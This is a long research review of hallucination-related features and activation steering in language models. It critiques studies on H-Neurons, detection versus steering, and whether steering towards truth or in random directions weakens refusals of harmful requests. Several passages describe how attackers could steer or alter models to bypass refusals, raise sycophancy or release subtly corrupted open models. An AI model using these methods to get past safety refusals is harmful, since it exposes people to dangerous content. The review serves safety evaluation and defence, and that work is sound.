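Earlier research got models to state chosen falsehoods without changing their activations directly. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) picked false answers in advance, for example that Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election, and used a program to search for inputs that produced them. Some inputs were ordinary questions with a few tokens replaced, and others were meaningless strings.

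The altered questions succeeded in 92% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 54% on LLaMA2-7B-chat, while the meaningless strings succeeded in 81% and 31%, respectively. The unrounded percentages match 24, 14, 21 and 8 successes out of 26, so the test set was probably very small. Both models are also small and date from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Yao and colleagues concluded that hallucination is a basic property of language models, comparable to the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. They supported this with a proof that someone who can freely alter the input vectors can make an attention block produce any chosen output. Real prompts are more restricted because they consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The proof is also not specific to false outputs. In a related experiment, the researchers altered Vicuna's input vectors and got it to produce 99.86%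 of the tokens in its vocabulary. This shows general control over the output, so the same kind of search could presumably also make a model state something true.

Forcing a model to write a sentence chosen in advance is also different from the everyday error of inventing a birthday, which Kalai and colleagues later explained without an adversary. *LLM Lies* still shows that an attacker who wants one specific falsehood may do better by changing the input than by amplifying a general tendency to hallucinate. The search for that input used the model's gradients, so the attacker still needed access to its parameters.

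### Making a model give way

The sycophancy and misleading-context tests in the H-Neurons study provide the main evidence that amplifying a hallucination feature can make a model easier to influence. Someone could in principle release an altered open model that behaves almost normally but is more easily misled by planted documents, and they or someone else could then exploit it. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the effects they measured were modest.

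For an attacker who wants a compliant model, a vector built for sycophancy is a more obvious choice than one built for hallucination. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* reports, in its first set of results, that HiDRA moved the sycophancy score from 0.53 without steering to 0.34 in one direction and 0.73 in the other. Extracting either vector takes the same kind of contrasting labelled examples, so the attacker gains little by going through hallucination.

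### Making a model comply with harmful requests

Evidence that hallucination features help with jailbreaks is even weaker. The H-Neurons test used only requests that already included jailbreak text. Tang and colleagues applied their hallucination vector during training, and it mostly helped preserve the model's refusals.

The most alarming examples from the *Science* research involve refusal rather than hallucination. UC San Diego reports that the researchers got a model to give instructions for using cocaine by weakening the concept of refusal, and MIT News describes a similar result with instructions for robbing a bank. These cases show that the method is dual-use, and that an attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests can look for the concept of refusal directly.

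Beaglehole and colleagues steered a model into supplying US Social Security numbers, and third-party verification services judged ten consecutive numbers valid. UC San Diego says it is unclear whether the numbers were real or fabricated, and a validity check may show only that a number could exist. An attacker who amplified a hallucination feature to weaken refusals would have the same doubt about every answer, which makes the feature awkward to use for this purpose.

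## Whether the features control hallucination or only mark it

Developers who want to correct a model by steering it and attackers who want to corrupt it both need features that affect how often the model hallucinates. Some features may predict hallucination without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. These features would still be enough for monitoring, which only requires prediction.

Sceptics suspect that hallucination involves so many parts of a model that a small set of neurons can mark it but have little effect on it. Most of their evidence comes from three re-tests of the H-Neurons, which Gao and colleagues had presented as both predictors of hallucination and a cause of over-compliance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the search on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Cavus and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, one of the six models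 in the original study, and its medical version, MedGemma-4B. *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* (Nguyen) also used Gemma-3-4B, but it is a blog post by one person, without peer review, so its figures deserve less trust than the others until somebody replicates them.

### How far the signal carries over

A universal sign of hallucination should look much the same across subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate classifier on each of six subjects and tested every classifier on all six. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on their own subjects and 0.563, not far above chance, on the others. Those trained on trivia, for example, scored 0.861 on trivia, 0.604 on science and 0.510 on code.

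Some classifiers did worse than chance on subjects they weren't trained on. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as more likely to be hallucinations than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature and that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons.

Their tasks weaken this conclusion. Only the trivia questions required a free-form answer. The legal and science questions were multiple choice, and in the other three tasks the model classified the sentiment of a financial sentence, the morality of an action, or whether a piece of code had a security flaw. Every wrong answer counted as a hallucination, though few people would use that word for misreading the tone of a sentence about company profits.

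The answer format could also produce some of the pattern. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often on one yes-or-no task and "no" too often on another. Most of its errors on the first task are then "yes" answers, so a classifier can do well there by picking neurons that are active when the model answers "yes". On the second task, the same classifier will be wrong more often than right. Law and science, the only subjects with several lettered options, also had the best transfer between them, 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects require structured logical reasoning, but the shared format is a simpler explanation.

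Cavus and colleagues kept the type of task constant and got better transfer. Their trivia classifier for Gemma scored 0.811 on trivia, 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from the web. Classifiers trained on the other two sets also scored above chance on all three, although the biomedical one scored only 0.626 on trivia. The signal seems to transfer between subjects when the model answers open questions, but hardly at all to a different kind of task. A developer could use one detector for many topics but would need to train a new one for a task such as code review.

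The researchers say their detection gaps exceed the original ones on two of the three datasets, but the two gaps are different quantities. Theirs is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original is the difference in accuracy between the selected neurons and randomly chosen ones. They also attribute the original figures to another model family, but the figures match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B. The replication of detection is still sound, because a classifier with only nine neurons did clearly better than chance on trivia.

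### Why the search could have picked other neurons

The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the classifier's absolute weights. Suppose that two neurons, A and B, always have the same score x, and that the classifier predicts best when their weighted scores add up to 2x. Giving A and B weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 produces the same predictions and the same penalty of 2λ, so the data give no reason to choose one over another.

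Real neurons are never identical, but when two are nearly so, tiny differences determine which one is selected. If B's score is 5% larger than A's throughout the training data, a weight of about 1.90 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A. The smaller weight has a smaller L1 penalty, so B gets all the weight. The list of H-Neurons then includes B and omits A, although the two carry the same information. A slightly different sample of questions might have reversed the selection. An L2 penalty, which is based on squared weights, tends to spread the weight across both neurons. If they are identical, the penalty is 4λ for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2λ for weights of 1 and 1.

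The score ignores the direction of the vector that a neuron adds to its layer's output. This matters when someone tries to change the model's behaviour, because neurons A and B can have the same score while their vectors point in different directions. If only A's vector pushes the model towards a false answer, B is still an excellent marker of hallucination, but silencing it would have no effect. A researcher who silenced only B could wrongly conclude that no neuron controls the behaviour.

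Cavus and colleagues found many such near-duplicates. Of the 22 neurons they selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share about half of their variation, so some of these pairs are only loosely related, but the closest reached 0.97. When the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with L2 and took the same number of top-ranked neurons for each dataset, the new lists shared one of ten neurons with the original lists for trivia, two of eight for biomedicine and none of four for web questions.

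The other re-tests also found that the selected neurons change with the setup. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.47 between the resulting lists. This measure is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of ten would have about six neurons in common. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering also changed the selection a lot. In Phi-3.5-mini, for example, the number of neurons selected for trivia rose from 71 to 171. In Nguyen's re-test, the neuron with the largest weight disappeared from the classifier when the penalty was weaker, and it failed several tests of whether it affected behaviour.

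The selection is not completely arbitrary, though. Gemma's short lists for trivia and biomedicine shared four neurons, which random picking would almost never produce. Three of Gemma's trivia neurons also appeared on MedGemma's biomedical list. But no neuron appeared on all three of Gemma's lists. The search probably picks a few neurons, partly by chance, from a much larger group that carries a signal of hallucination.

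### Switching the neurons off

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three of their models, on 200 new questions per subject. Silencing the neurons raised the error rate by 0.0019, or about two more wrong answers per thousand questions, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations lowered the error rate by 0.0006. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the neurons as "diagnostic markers" of hallucination that are not sufficient as "causal levers".

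This null result is informative because the measurement was fairly precise. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points, so an average effect of even one point would probably have shown up. But the tasks left little room for the neurons to change the answers. A model that must choose between A, B, C and D cannot say "I don't know", so a neuron that affects whether the model answers at all would have no visible effect on most of these questions. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so a small shift in the probabilities would change an answer only if two options were almost tied. Vaddi and Vaddi point out that the original study measured over-compliance instead of factual accuracy, and that the neurons may affect one and not the other.

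Cavus and colleagues did find an effect on open questions. They measured the share of correct answers with the neurons silenced, unchanged and doubled, and repeated the test with random neurons from the same layers:

| Model and questions | Silenced | Unchanged | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, trivia | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma-4B, biomedical | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

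Silencing the neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 0.496 to 0.472, a statistically significant drop (p < 0.001) that they regard as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. But if these neurons make the model state falsehoods, silencing them should have removed wrong answers, and accuracy should have risen or at least stayed level. A developer who silenced them to make Gemma more truthful would have got fewer correct answers.

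The marking scheme is one possible explanation. The study's automatic judge counts any reply with an explicit refusal as incorrect, so "I don't know" scores the same as an invented answer. For example, a model might get 50 of 100 questions right before the neurons are silenced. If silencing them makes it more cautious, it might say "I don't know" to eight questions it used to get wrong and two it used to get right. Its accuracy would fall from 50% to 48%, even though it would make eight fewer false statements. Accuracy would also fall to 48% if silencing simply damaged the model and turned two right answers into wrong ones, so the score alone can't show whether the model has become more honest or just worse.

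The results of doubling the neurons' values fit this explanation less well, because accuracy fell in both models, and in MedGemma it fell further than when the neurons were silenced. If silencing makes a model more cautious, doubling should make it less cautious, which would leave accuracy the same or raise it slightly. The drop looks more like a general disturbance from moving the neurons away from their normal values in either direction.

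The comparison with random neurons also supports a weaker claim than the researchers make. In Gemma, silencing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from silencing the H-Neurons. In MedGemma, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than the 0.9 points from silencing the H-Neurons. The significance test compared the model with its H-Neurons silenced to the unchanged model, so it shows that silencing them had an effect, but not that they matter more than other neurons.

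Two differences from the original procedure may have contributed. First, Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength partly to keep trivia performance high when neurons were suppressed, which would have excluded some of the neurons that Gemma needs for correct answers. Cavus and colleagues used one fixed strength. Second, the original study kept refusals out of its set of wrong answers. In the re-test, refusals could enter the training data as hallucinations, so some of the selected neurons may respond to refusals rather than made-up answers.

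Neither re-test reports separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for when the neurons were scaled. These counts would be easy to collect and would show whether suppression works as its supporters hope.

### Fewer extra jailbreaks, but worse answers

Nguyen examined compliance, where the original claim was strongest, and found more of an effect. A classifier with 38 neurons recognised hallucinated trivia answers with 76.5% accuracy, close to the original 76.9%. Amplifying the neurons made the model follow misleading context 6.3 percentage points more often, while scaling random neurons made no difference. The model gave the same result at every scaling strength on 86% of the questions, so the neurons seem to affect decisions that were already close.

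In this test Nguyen also found a measurement error that may explain some of the irregular curves in the original study. At high scaling factors the model began to write out its answer in words instead of giving the letter of an option. The scoring program counted this as non-compliance, so the model appeared to resist the misleading text. After Nguyen matched the written answers to the options, compliance continued to rise.

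The results for harmful requests changed even more when replies were allowed to run longer. With replies cut off at 256 tokens, which Nguyen presents as the original paper's procedure, scaling the neurons up raised the share of harmful replies by 6.2 percentage points. With replies of up to 5,000 tokens, the rise was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant. At low scaling factors, the model tended to begin with a long disclaimer and reach the harmful part only after the cut-off, so the judge saw only the safe part. At high factors, the disclaimer was shorter and the harmful part began before the cut-off. Much of the apparent increase in jailbreaks therefore came from harmful content appearing earlier in the reply.

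Nguyen then graded the severity of each full-length reply. The share of replies in the most severe category, those with specific and usable harmful content, rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. Harmful content also grew from 58% to 73% of each reply. About three-quarters of the increase in the number of harmful replies came from restoring the silenced neurons to normal, while the entire increase in severity came from amplifying them beyond normal.

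If this result holds up, the neurons control something closer to hesitation than to the decision whether to comply. It would also mean that counting harmful replies misses most of what an attacker gains. But Nguyen introduced the severity scale after the simpler measure had stopped showing a clear effect, and researchers who try several measures are more likely to get a striking result by chance. Another team would need to apply the same scale to other models, ideally after deciding in advance what to measure.

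### Good detectors can be poor levers

The gap between marking and controlling is not peculiar to hallucination. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared about a dozen methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer they studied, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For detection, a method had to tell texts that express the concept from texts that do not. For steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F), and the overall score was the harmonic mean

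S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that never mentions the bridge therefore scores nothing, and neither does gibberish about the bridge. The averages were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
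| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but almost the worst for steering. The two rows for sparse autoencoders show that choosing features that detect the concept far better did not improve steering at all. There was a similar gap in O'Neill and colleagues' work, where steering made the summaries repetitive.

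ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did reasonably well at both detecting a concept and steering towards it. It trains a single direction to do both, so a feature that marks a concept can evidently also control it if researchers select it for both jobs. The H-Neurons came from a search for good predictors of hallucination, so there was never much reason to expect them to give the strongest available control over it.

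Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the published feature labels were poor. They relabelled the features of Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. Steering with the best-matched features worked nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning, but not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt. They also filtered the features by their effect on the output, but removing this filter made little difference, which suggests that a topic feature with an accurate label can usually steer the model.

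Hallucination is harder to label than a topic such as baseball, because whether a date in a text is wrong depends on facts outside the text. A feature that reliably accompanies wrong dates may represent an unfamiliar name, low confidence or a guessing style, and each of these would respond differently to steering. In an extreme case, Nguyen's first attempt at inference-time intervention used a probe with an AUROC of 0.999, but the resulting direction had no effect on the model. Nguyen found the figure suspicious and reworked the procedure. The revised method improved multiple-choice truthfulness by 6.3 points but made the model abstain when it had to write a free-form answer.

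### Whether a feature's label names a cause

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that are easy to describe are also good for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by how well they worked for steering. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

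They then selected features by their effects instead of by what activates them. They amplified each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next words changed, and kept the features that caused the largest change. This improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. A developer or attacker looking for a feature to steer with should therefore test the effects of many candidates and not rely on their descriptions.

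A feature's label can mislead even if it passes one steering test, because it may describe what the feature accompanies at its ordinary strength without predicting what it causes at other strengths. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that is most active on disclaimers such as "as an AI". Without steering, the model produced such disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. Adding the feature's direction, which would be expected to increase the disclaimers, reduced the rate to zero at the highest strength. At half that strength, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. Steering a disclaimer feature in Gemma-2-2B in the negative direction had a similar effect, replacing the disclaimer with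 a collective "we".

For hallucination features, this means that a test at one strength is weak evidence about other strengths. A steering factor that halves hallucination in a developer's test might have quite a different effect when doubled. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that the usual checks for damaged text, which look for loops and abnormal length, missed cases where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Steering experiments that rely on such checks may therefore underestimate how much steering a feature damages the text.

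### When a non-unique handle is enough

Supporters of steering can accept most of this. Steering does not require finding the only neurons that carry a signal, or even the best ones. If neurons A and B both make the model more likely to guess and the search lists only B, it gives a false picture of where guessing happens, but silencing B still weakens that tendency. Cavus and colleagues similarly reject the claim that the neurons are the unique location of hallucination but maintain that changing them as a group has an effect. On misleading context, changing Nguyen's selected neurons altered the model's behaviour and changing random ones did not, which is the kind of effect steering needs.

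The arbitrariness of L1 selection also affects only short lists of neurons. A direction computed from average activations includes every neuron whose average differs between the two sets of texts, so it includes both A and B. Inference-time intervention and the unknown-entity direction that Ferrando and colleagues found had much larger effects than any re-test of H-Neurons has shown, and both outperformed random directions. Evidence that changing a few dozen neurons has little effect is therefore weak evidence against steering in general.

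Suppression can achieve less when only some of the neurons that drive guessing have been identified. If ten neurons contribute equally and only two have been identified, silencing those two removes at most 20% of the combined effect, whereas tripling them adds 40%. Within the range of scaling factors that researchers usually test, amplification can change the neurons' contribution more than suppression can, which favours the attacker. A developer could suppress guessing further by using negative factors or subtracting a direction, but with a greater risk of side effects.

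Suppressing the whole group can also damage unrelated answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features of Qwen3-1.7B that all seemed to steer the model's reflective, philosophical style. Suppressing any one of them left ordinary tasks such as recipes intact. Suppressing all three sometimes emptied recipes of their content, leaving sentences full of placeholders. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers disturbed the activations equally strongly in random directions. The three features could substitute for one another, and together they supported something the model needed for unrelated tasks. If hallucination features behave the same way, a developer can choose either a small intervention that the remaining neurons partly compensate for or a large one that damages ordinary answers. An attacker who wants believable falsehoods faces a similar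 choice.

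## Whether making a model more truthful weakens its refusals

Making a model more truthful could weaken its refusals of harmful requests, such as requests to write malware, because truthfulness involves stating what the model knows and refusal involves withholding it. Experimental results are mixed. In one study, steering Llama-3 towards true answers eliminated most of its refusals. In others, methods that reduced hallucination made models harder to jailbreak.

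### Steering Llama-3 towards true answers

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) applied inference-time intervention and TruthX to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods improved its answers on TruthfulQA but also raised the attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests. They used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the replies as safe or unsafe.

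The researchers then looked for a single direction with the same effect. They trained the model to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, but let training change only a LoRA adapter of rank one. Such an adapter adds to a layer's output a vector of the form

Δ = (a · x) b

where x is the layer's input and a and b are learned vectors. The number a · x varies with the text, but the addition always points along b, so training on wrong answers turns b into a hallucination direction. Subtracting it should make the model more accurate. On TruthfulQA questions kept out of training, and on the harmful requests, the results were:

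| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 towards hallucination | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 towards truth | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 towards truth | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 towards truth | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 towards truth | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 towards truth | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

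None of the strengths tested gave a large gain in accuracy while keeping the refusals intact. At strengths 1 and 2, the effects on accuracy and refusals were both small. Strength 2 raised accuracy by 1.2 points and worsened the AdvBench result by 1.4 points, which a developer might accept. Strength 3 produced half of the accuracy gain seen at the highest strength, but the model complied with more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. At the highest strength, the model still got about three-quarters of the TruthfulQA questions wrong and gave unsafe answers to about three-quarters of the AdvBench requests.

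Some of the printed examples raise doubts about what the steering did. Two replies from the steered model begin with "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy", which suggests that steering was disrupting the text. Under inference-time intervention, one attack listed as successful is a tutorial on lighting a campfire in a fire pit, which few people would call harmful. The paper also illustrates the trade-off with a question about race and crime that the original model refuses and the truthful version answers with official-looking statistics. All six crime rates in that answer end in 44.6 or 44.9, a pattern real statistics would be unlikely to show, so steering probably replaced a refusal with a hallucination.

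### Attention heads that seem to serve both purposes

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by shared parts. They switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of a wrong answer compared with a right one. With P for the probability when the head is working and P′ for the probability when it is off, the score is

C = [log P(wrong) − log P′(wrong)] − [log P(right) − log P′(right)]

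If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, then C is 0.4 and the head favours the wrong answer. The researchers computed C on 800 TruthfulQA questions with two options each, and on 157 harmful requests where the options were a refusal and a harmful reply.

The heads that promoted wrong answers overlapped notably with those that promoted refusals, and steering towards truth weakened both groups. When the researchers suppressed the 20 most important shared heads in the unsteered model, attack success rose significantly. They suspect that aggressive safety training causes this overlap. On this account, training a model to withhold harmful information also trains some heads to suppress facts in general, so anything that restores those facts weakens refusals.

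The evidence for this account has gaps. The 157 harmful requests were ones that steering had already stopped the model from refusing, so it is not surprising that steering weakened the heads that promoted refusal on them. Both tests also asked the model to reply with the letter A or B, so heads that help it pick a letter could appear in both groups even if they have nothing to do with truth or safety. The suppression experiment compares the altered model only with the intact one, so it does not show whether suppressing 20 other heads would have weakened refusals too.

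### Where less hallucination meant fewer jailbreaks

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, found the opposite in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open models that take both images and text. They applied OPERA and VCD, two methods for reducing hallucinations about images, and then attacked the models with two kinds of jailbreak. With VCD, the success rate of one attack on MiniGPT-4 fell from 74.8% to 25.2%. Across both models and both attacks, the two methods lowered success rates by 40 to 52 percentage points, about as much as two defences designed against jailbreaks, which lowered them by 37 to 54 points.

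The jailbreak defences also reduced hallucination, raising the share of correct answers on two visual hallucination tests by 11 to 15 points, compared with 16 to 26 points for OPERA and VCD. These defences are text added to the prompt. One tells the model to examine the image carefully, which may be enough to explain the improvement it produced. The defences may also make a model more cautious in general, which would fit the idea of over-compliance.

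Jin and colleagues' mathematical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. They describe a jailbreak as an input that minimises −log p, where p is the probability of a chosen harmful output. They describe hallucination as misdirected attention, with a loss whose main term is −log A, where A is the share of attention that goes to a chosen position in the input. A second term, weighted by a number λ, deals with attention to the other positions. They first show that the two losses approach the same limit as p and A approach 1 and λ approaches 0. But −log 1 is 0, so both losses would approach zero even if the two problems were unrelated. Their second result, that the gradients of the two losses align, requires a large λ, so the two results do not apply at the same time.

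The gradients measured on 50 common-sense questions, with the images turned off, had a similarity above 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. This shows that similar changes to the input can redirect attention and force a chosen output. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because a model that attends to an odd position has not necessarily produced a false statement.

The drop in jailbreaks may have a simpler explanation. Both attacks work partly through the image, and OPERA and VCD change how much a model relies on visual input. The two methods could therefore make such attacks less effective without strengthening the model's refusal of a typed request.

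Two results on text-only models agree with Jin and colleagues' experiments, though. Suppressing H-Neurons lowered compliance with harmful requests. Attacks also succeeded less often on models fine-tuned with Tang and colleagues' preventative steering against hallucination than on models fine-tuned without it.

Differences in how often the models complied with harmful requests before correction may explain part of the disagreement. Unsteered Llama-3 complied with only about four of the roughly 500 AdvBench requests, so Mahmoud and colleagues could hardly have observed an improvement. In the image experiments, the attacks already succeeded 75% to 86% of the time before any correction, which left little room for an increase. The H-Neurons test also added jailbreak text to every request. Correcting hallucination may make a model more likely to comply with a plain harmful request and less likely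 to comply with an elaborate one, but nobody has tried both kinds of request on the same corrected model.

### What a push in any direction does to refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues' account assumes that steering weakens refusals because truth and refusal share parts of the model. Checking this requires knowing whether steering with a vector unrelated to either also weakens refusals.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a language model's activations mediates refusal. This direction is usually computed as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. A steering vector orthogonal to it should not affect refusal, at least in the layer where the vector is added.

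Korznikov and colleagues tested this with random vectors. They tried 1,000 random directions on each model, using 100 harmful requests that the models all refused without steering. Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time with a vector three-quarters as long as its average activation. Qwen2.5-7B complied 3.8% of the time with a vector half as long as its average activation. Across models and requests, random steering raised harmful compliance from zero to between 1% and 13%.

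General damage to the model does not explain these figures. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1% at this strength, and the judge counted incoherent replies as safe. The researchers checked 100 of the replies the judge had labelled harmful and disagreed with six of the labels.

Steering Llama with 1,000 SAE features gave an average of 4.6%, about the same as random vectors, and 817 of the features bypassed at least one refusal. The most effective feature bypassed 35 of the 100 refusals, although its label concerns modal verbs such as "might". In a separate test with a single request, SAE features did better than random vectors by 1 to 4 percentage points.

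The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. Steering with a vector three-quarters as long as the average activation, at a similarity of 0.027, changes the refusal component by about 2% of the average activation's length. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with how the model arrives at a refusal, especially in the early and middle layers, rather than simply subtracting the refusal direction.

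Steering a model towards Portuguese, as in one of Korznikov and colleagues' examples, can reduce its refusals, just as steering it towards truth can. A drop in refusals after steering is therefore weak evidence that the steered property is related to refusal.

### Truthfulness or the size of the push

Random steering does not obviously explain the 74.8% result for Llama-3. It averaged only 4.6%, and even the most effective SAE feature defeated only 35% of the refusals. If similar figures held in the truthfulness experiment, the truthfulness direction would have an effect that ordinary directions do not.

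But the pushes may have differed greatly in size. Korznikov and colleagues scaled their vectors to the length of the activations, while Mahmoud and colleagues multiplied their vector by a number between 1 and 5, regardless of the activations' length. A larger push can matter a great deal. For one harmful request, random vectors twice as long as the average activation made Llama-3.1-8B comply 18% of the time. The two studies also used different versions of Llama, different requests and different judges.

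Mahmoud and colleagues did not run the obvious control of steering with random vectors of the same length as theirs. An even simpler check would have been to steer equally far towards hallucination. At strengths 3 to 5 in that direction, attack success should also rise if the size of the push breaks refusals, but stay low if truthfulness is responsible. The published results for steering towards hallucination stop at strength 1, where steering in either direction had almost no effect on refusals.

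Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, provide evidence that the direction matters as well as the size. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow unsafe task, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated areas. To test whether steering could also cause this, Cao and colleagues ran the original model and a model fine-tuned on insecure code on the same prompts, averaged the difference between their activations, and added the resulting vector to the original model.

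The steered models gave harmful answers to requests unrelated to code. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the share of StrongReject requests that got a harmful and coherent answer from 2.2% to 20.5%, although the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave such answers to only 0.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, the share rose from 1.6% to 57.5%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not produce comparable increases. If the two kinds of vector are similar in length, this is good evidence that steering is not equally dangerous in every direction.

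Here too, the push had a large effect only past a certain strength. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful replies was 0.3% at strength 1 and 37.4% at strength 2.5. At strength 5 it fell to zero, but only because the model had stopped making sense. Its average coherence score dropped from 94 to 4 out of 100. A developer who looked only at harmful replies might think the model had become safe again.

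Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice also made Qwen3.5-27B more harmful. False medical advice is close to hallucination, so a push towards falsehood weakened refusals here, while a push away from falsehood weakened them in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Both results make sense if many strong pushes weaken refusals, some much more than others. Cao and colleagues also cite Xiong and colleagues' experiment, in which steering models to produce structured output such as JSON, a data format, made jailbreaks more successful, even though writing JSON doesn't change how truthful a model is.

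The truthfulness direction in Llama-3 probably weakens refusals more than a typical vector would, but the experiments do not show that it does so by making the model more truthful. Training a model to answer every TruthfulQA question wrongly may also change how readily it answers at all, and steering in the opposite direction could then make it too willing to answer. Several steered replies to harmful requests do begin by saying that the model is happy to help.

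### What each study counts as hallucination

The studies also correct different kinds of error. Mahmoud and colleagues define hallucination as false output from a model that has access to the right facts, and measure it with TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Jin and colleagues use the term for misjudging a picture, such as giving the wrong answer about which of two yellow lines is longer. The H-Neurons were identified using trivia questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts.

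Different kinds of false answers need different remedies, which could affect refusals in different ways. Correcting a model that repeats a popular myth means giving more weight to accurate information it has learned, which might also make it more likely to share other learned information. If a model invents an answer to a trivia question, it may have no better answer to give, and the best correction is to make it decline more often. That tendency could plausibly carry over to harmful requests.

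Declining to answer a factual question is a different behaviour from refusing a harmful request. In Li and colleagues' experiments, stronger inference-time intervention made models reply "I have no comment" more often. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same method made Llama-3 refuse fewer harmful requests. If both effects occur in one model, a developer who saw it decline more factual questions could wrongly conclude that it had become more cautious overall.

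A fair test would steer one model's activations to correct both its misconceptions and its fabrications, using steering vectors of equal length. It would then compare attack success rates on plain and disguised harmful requests with the rates after steering with random vectors. The tools for this exist, and the models involved are small.

### Keeping training away from refusal features

If truth and refusal overlap, a developer could try to change one while protecting the other. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to do this during fine-tuning. They train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads. They then look for features that matter when the model refuses about 200 harmful requests, and for features that matter when it processes wrong answers to 500 common-sense questions. They discard the features in both groups. The remaining refusal features span a subspace S, the set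 of all directions formed by combining them.

Before each training step, the method removes the part of the gradient g that lies in the subspace:

g⊥ = g − Π_S(g)

where Π_S(g) is the projection of g onto S. Suppose that S contains the single direction r = (0.6, 0.8) and that the gradient is g = (2, 1). Then g · r = 2, so the projection is 2r = (1.2, 1.6), and the corrected gradient is (0.8, −0.6). Its product with r is zero, so this step teaches the model something without moving it along the refusal direction.

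The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions, once with harmless data only and once with harmful instructions and answers mixed in at 10%. Their method uses LoRA, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning:

| Training data and method | Average accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
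| Harmless, with projection | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Partly harmful, ordinary LoRA | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
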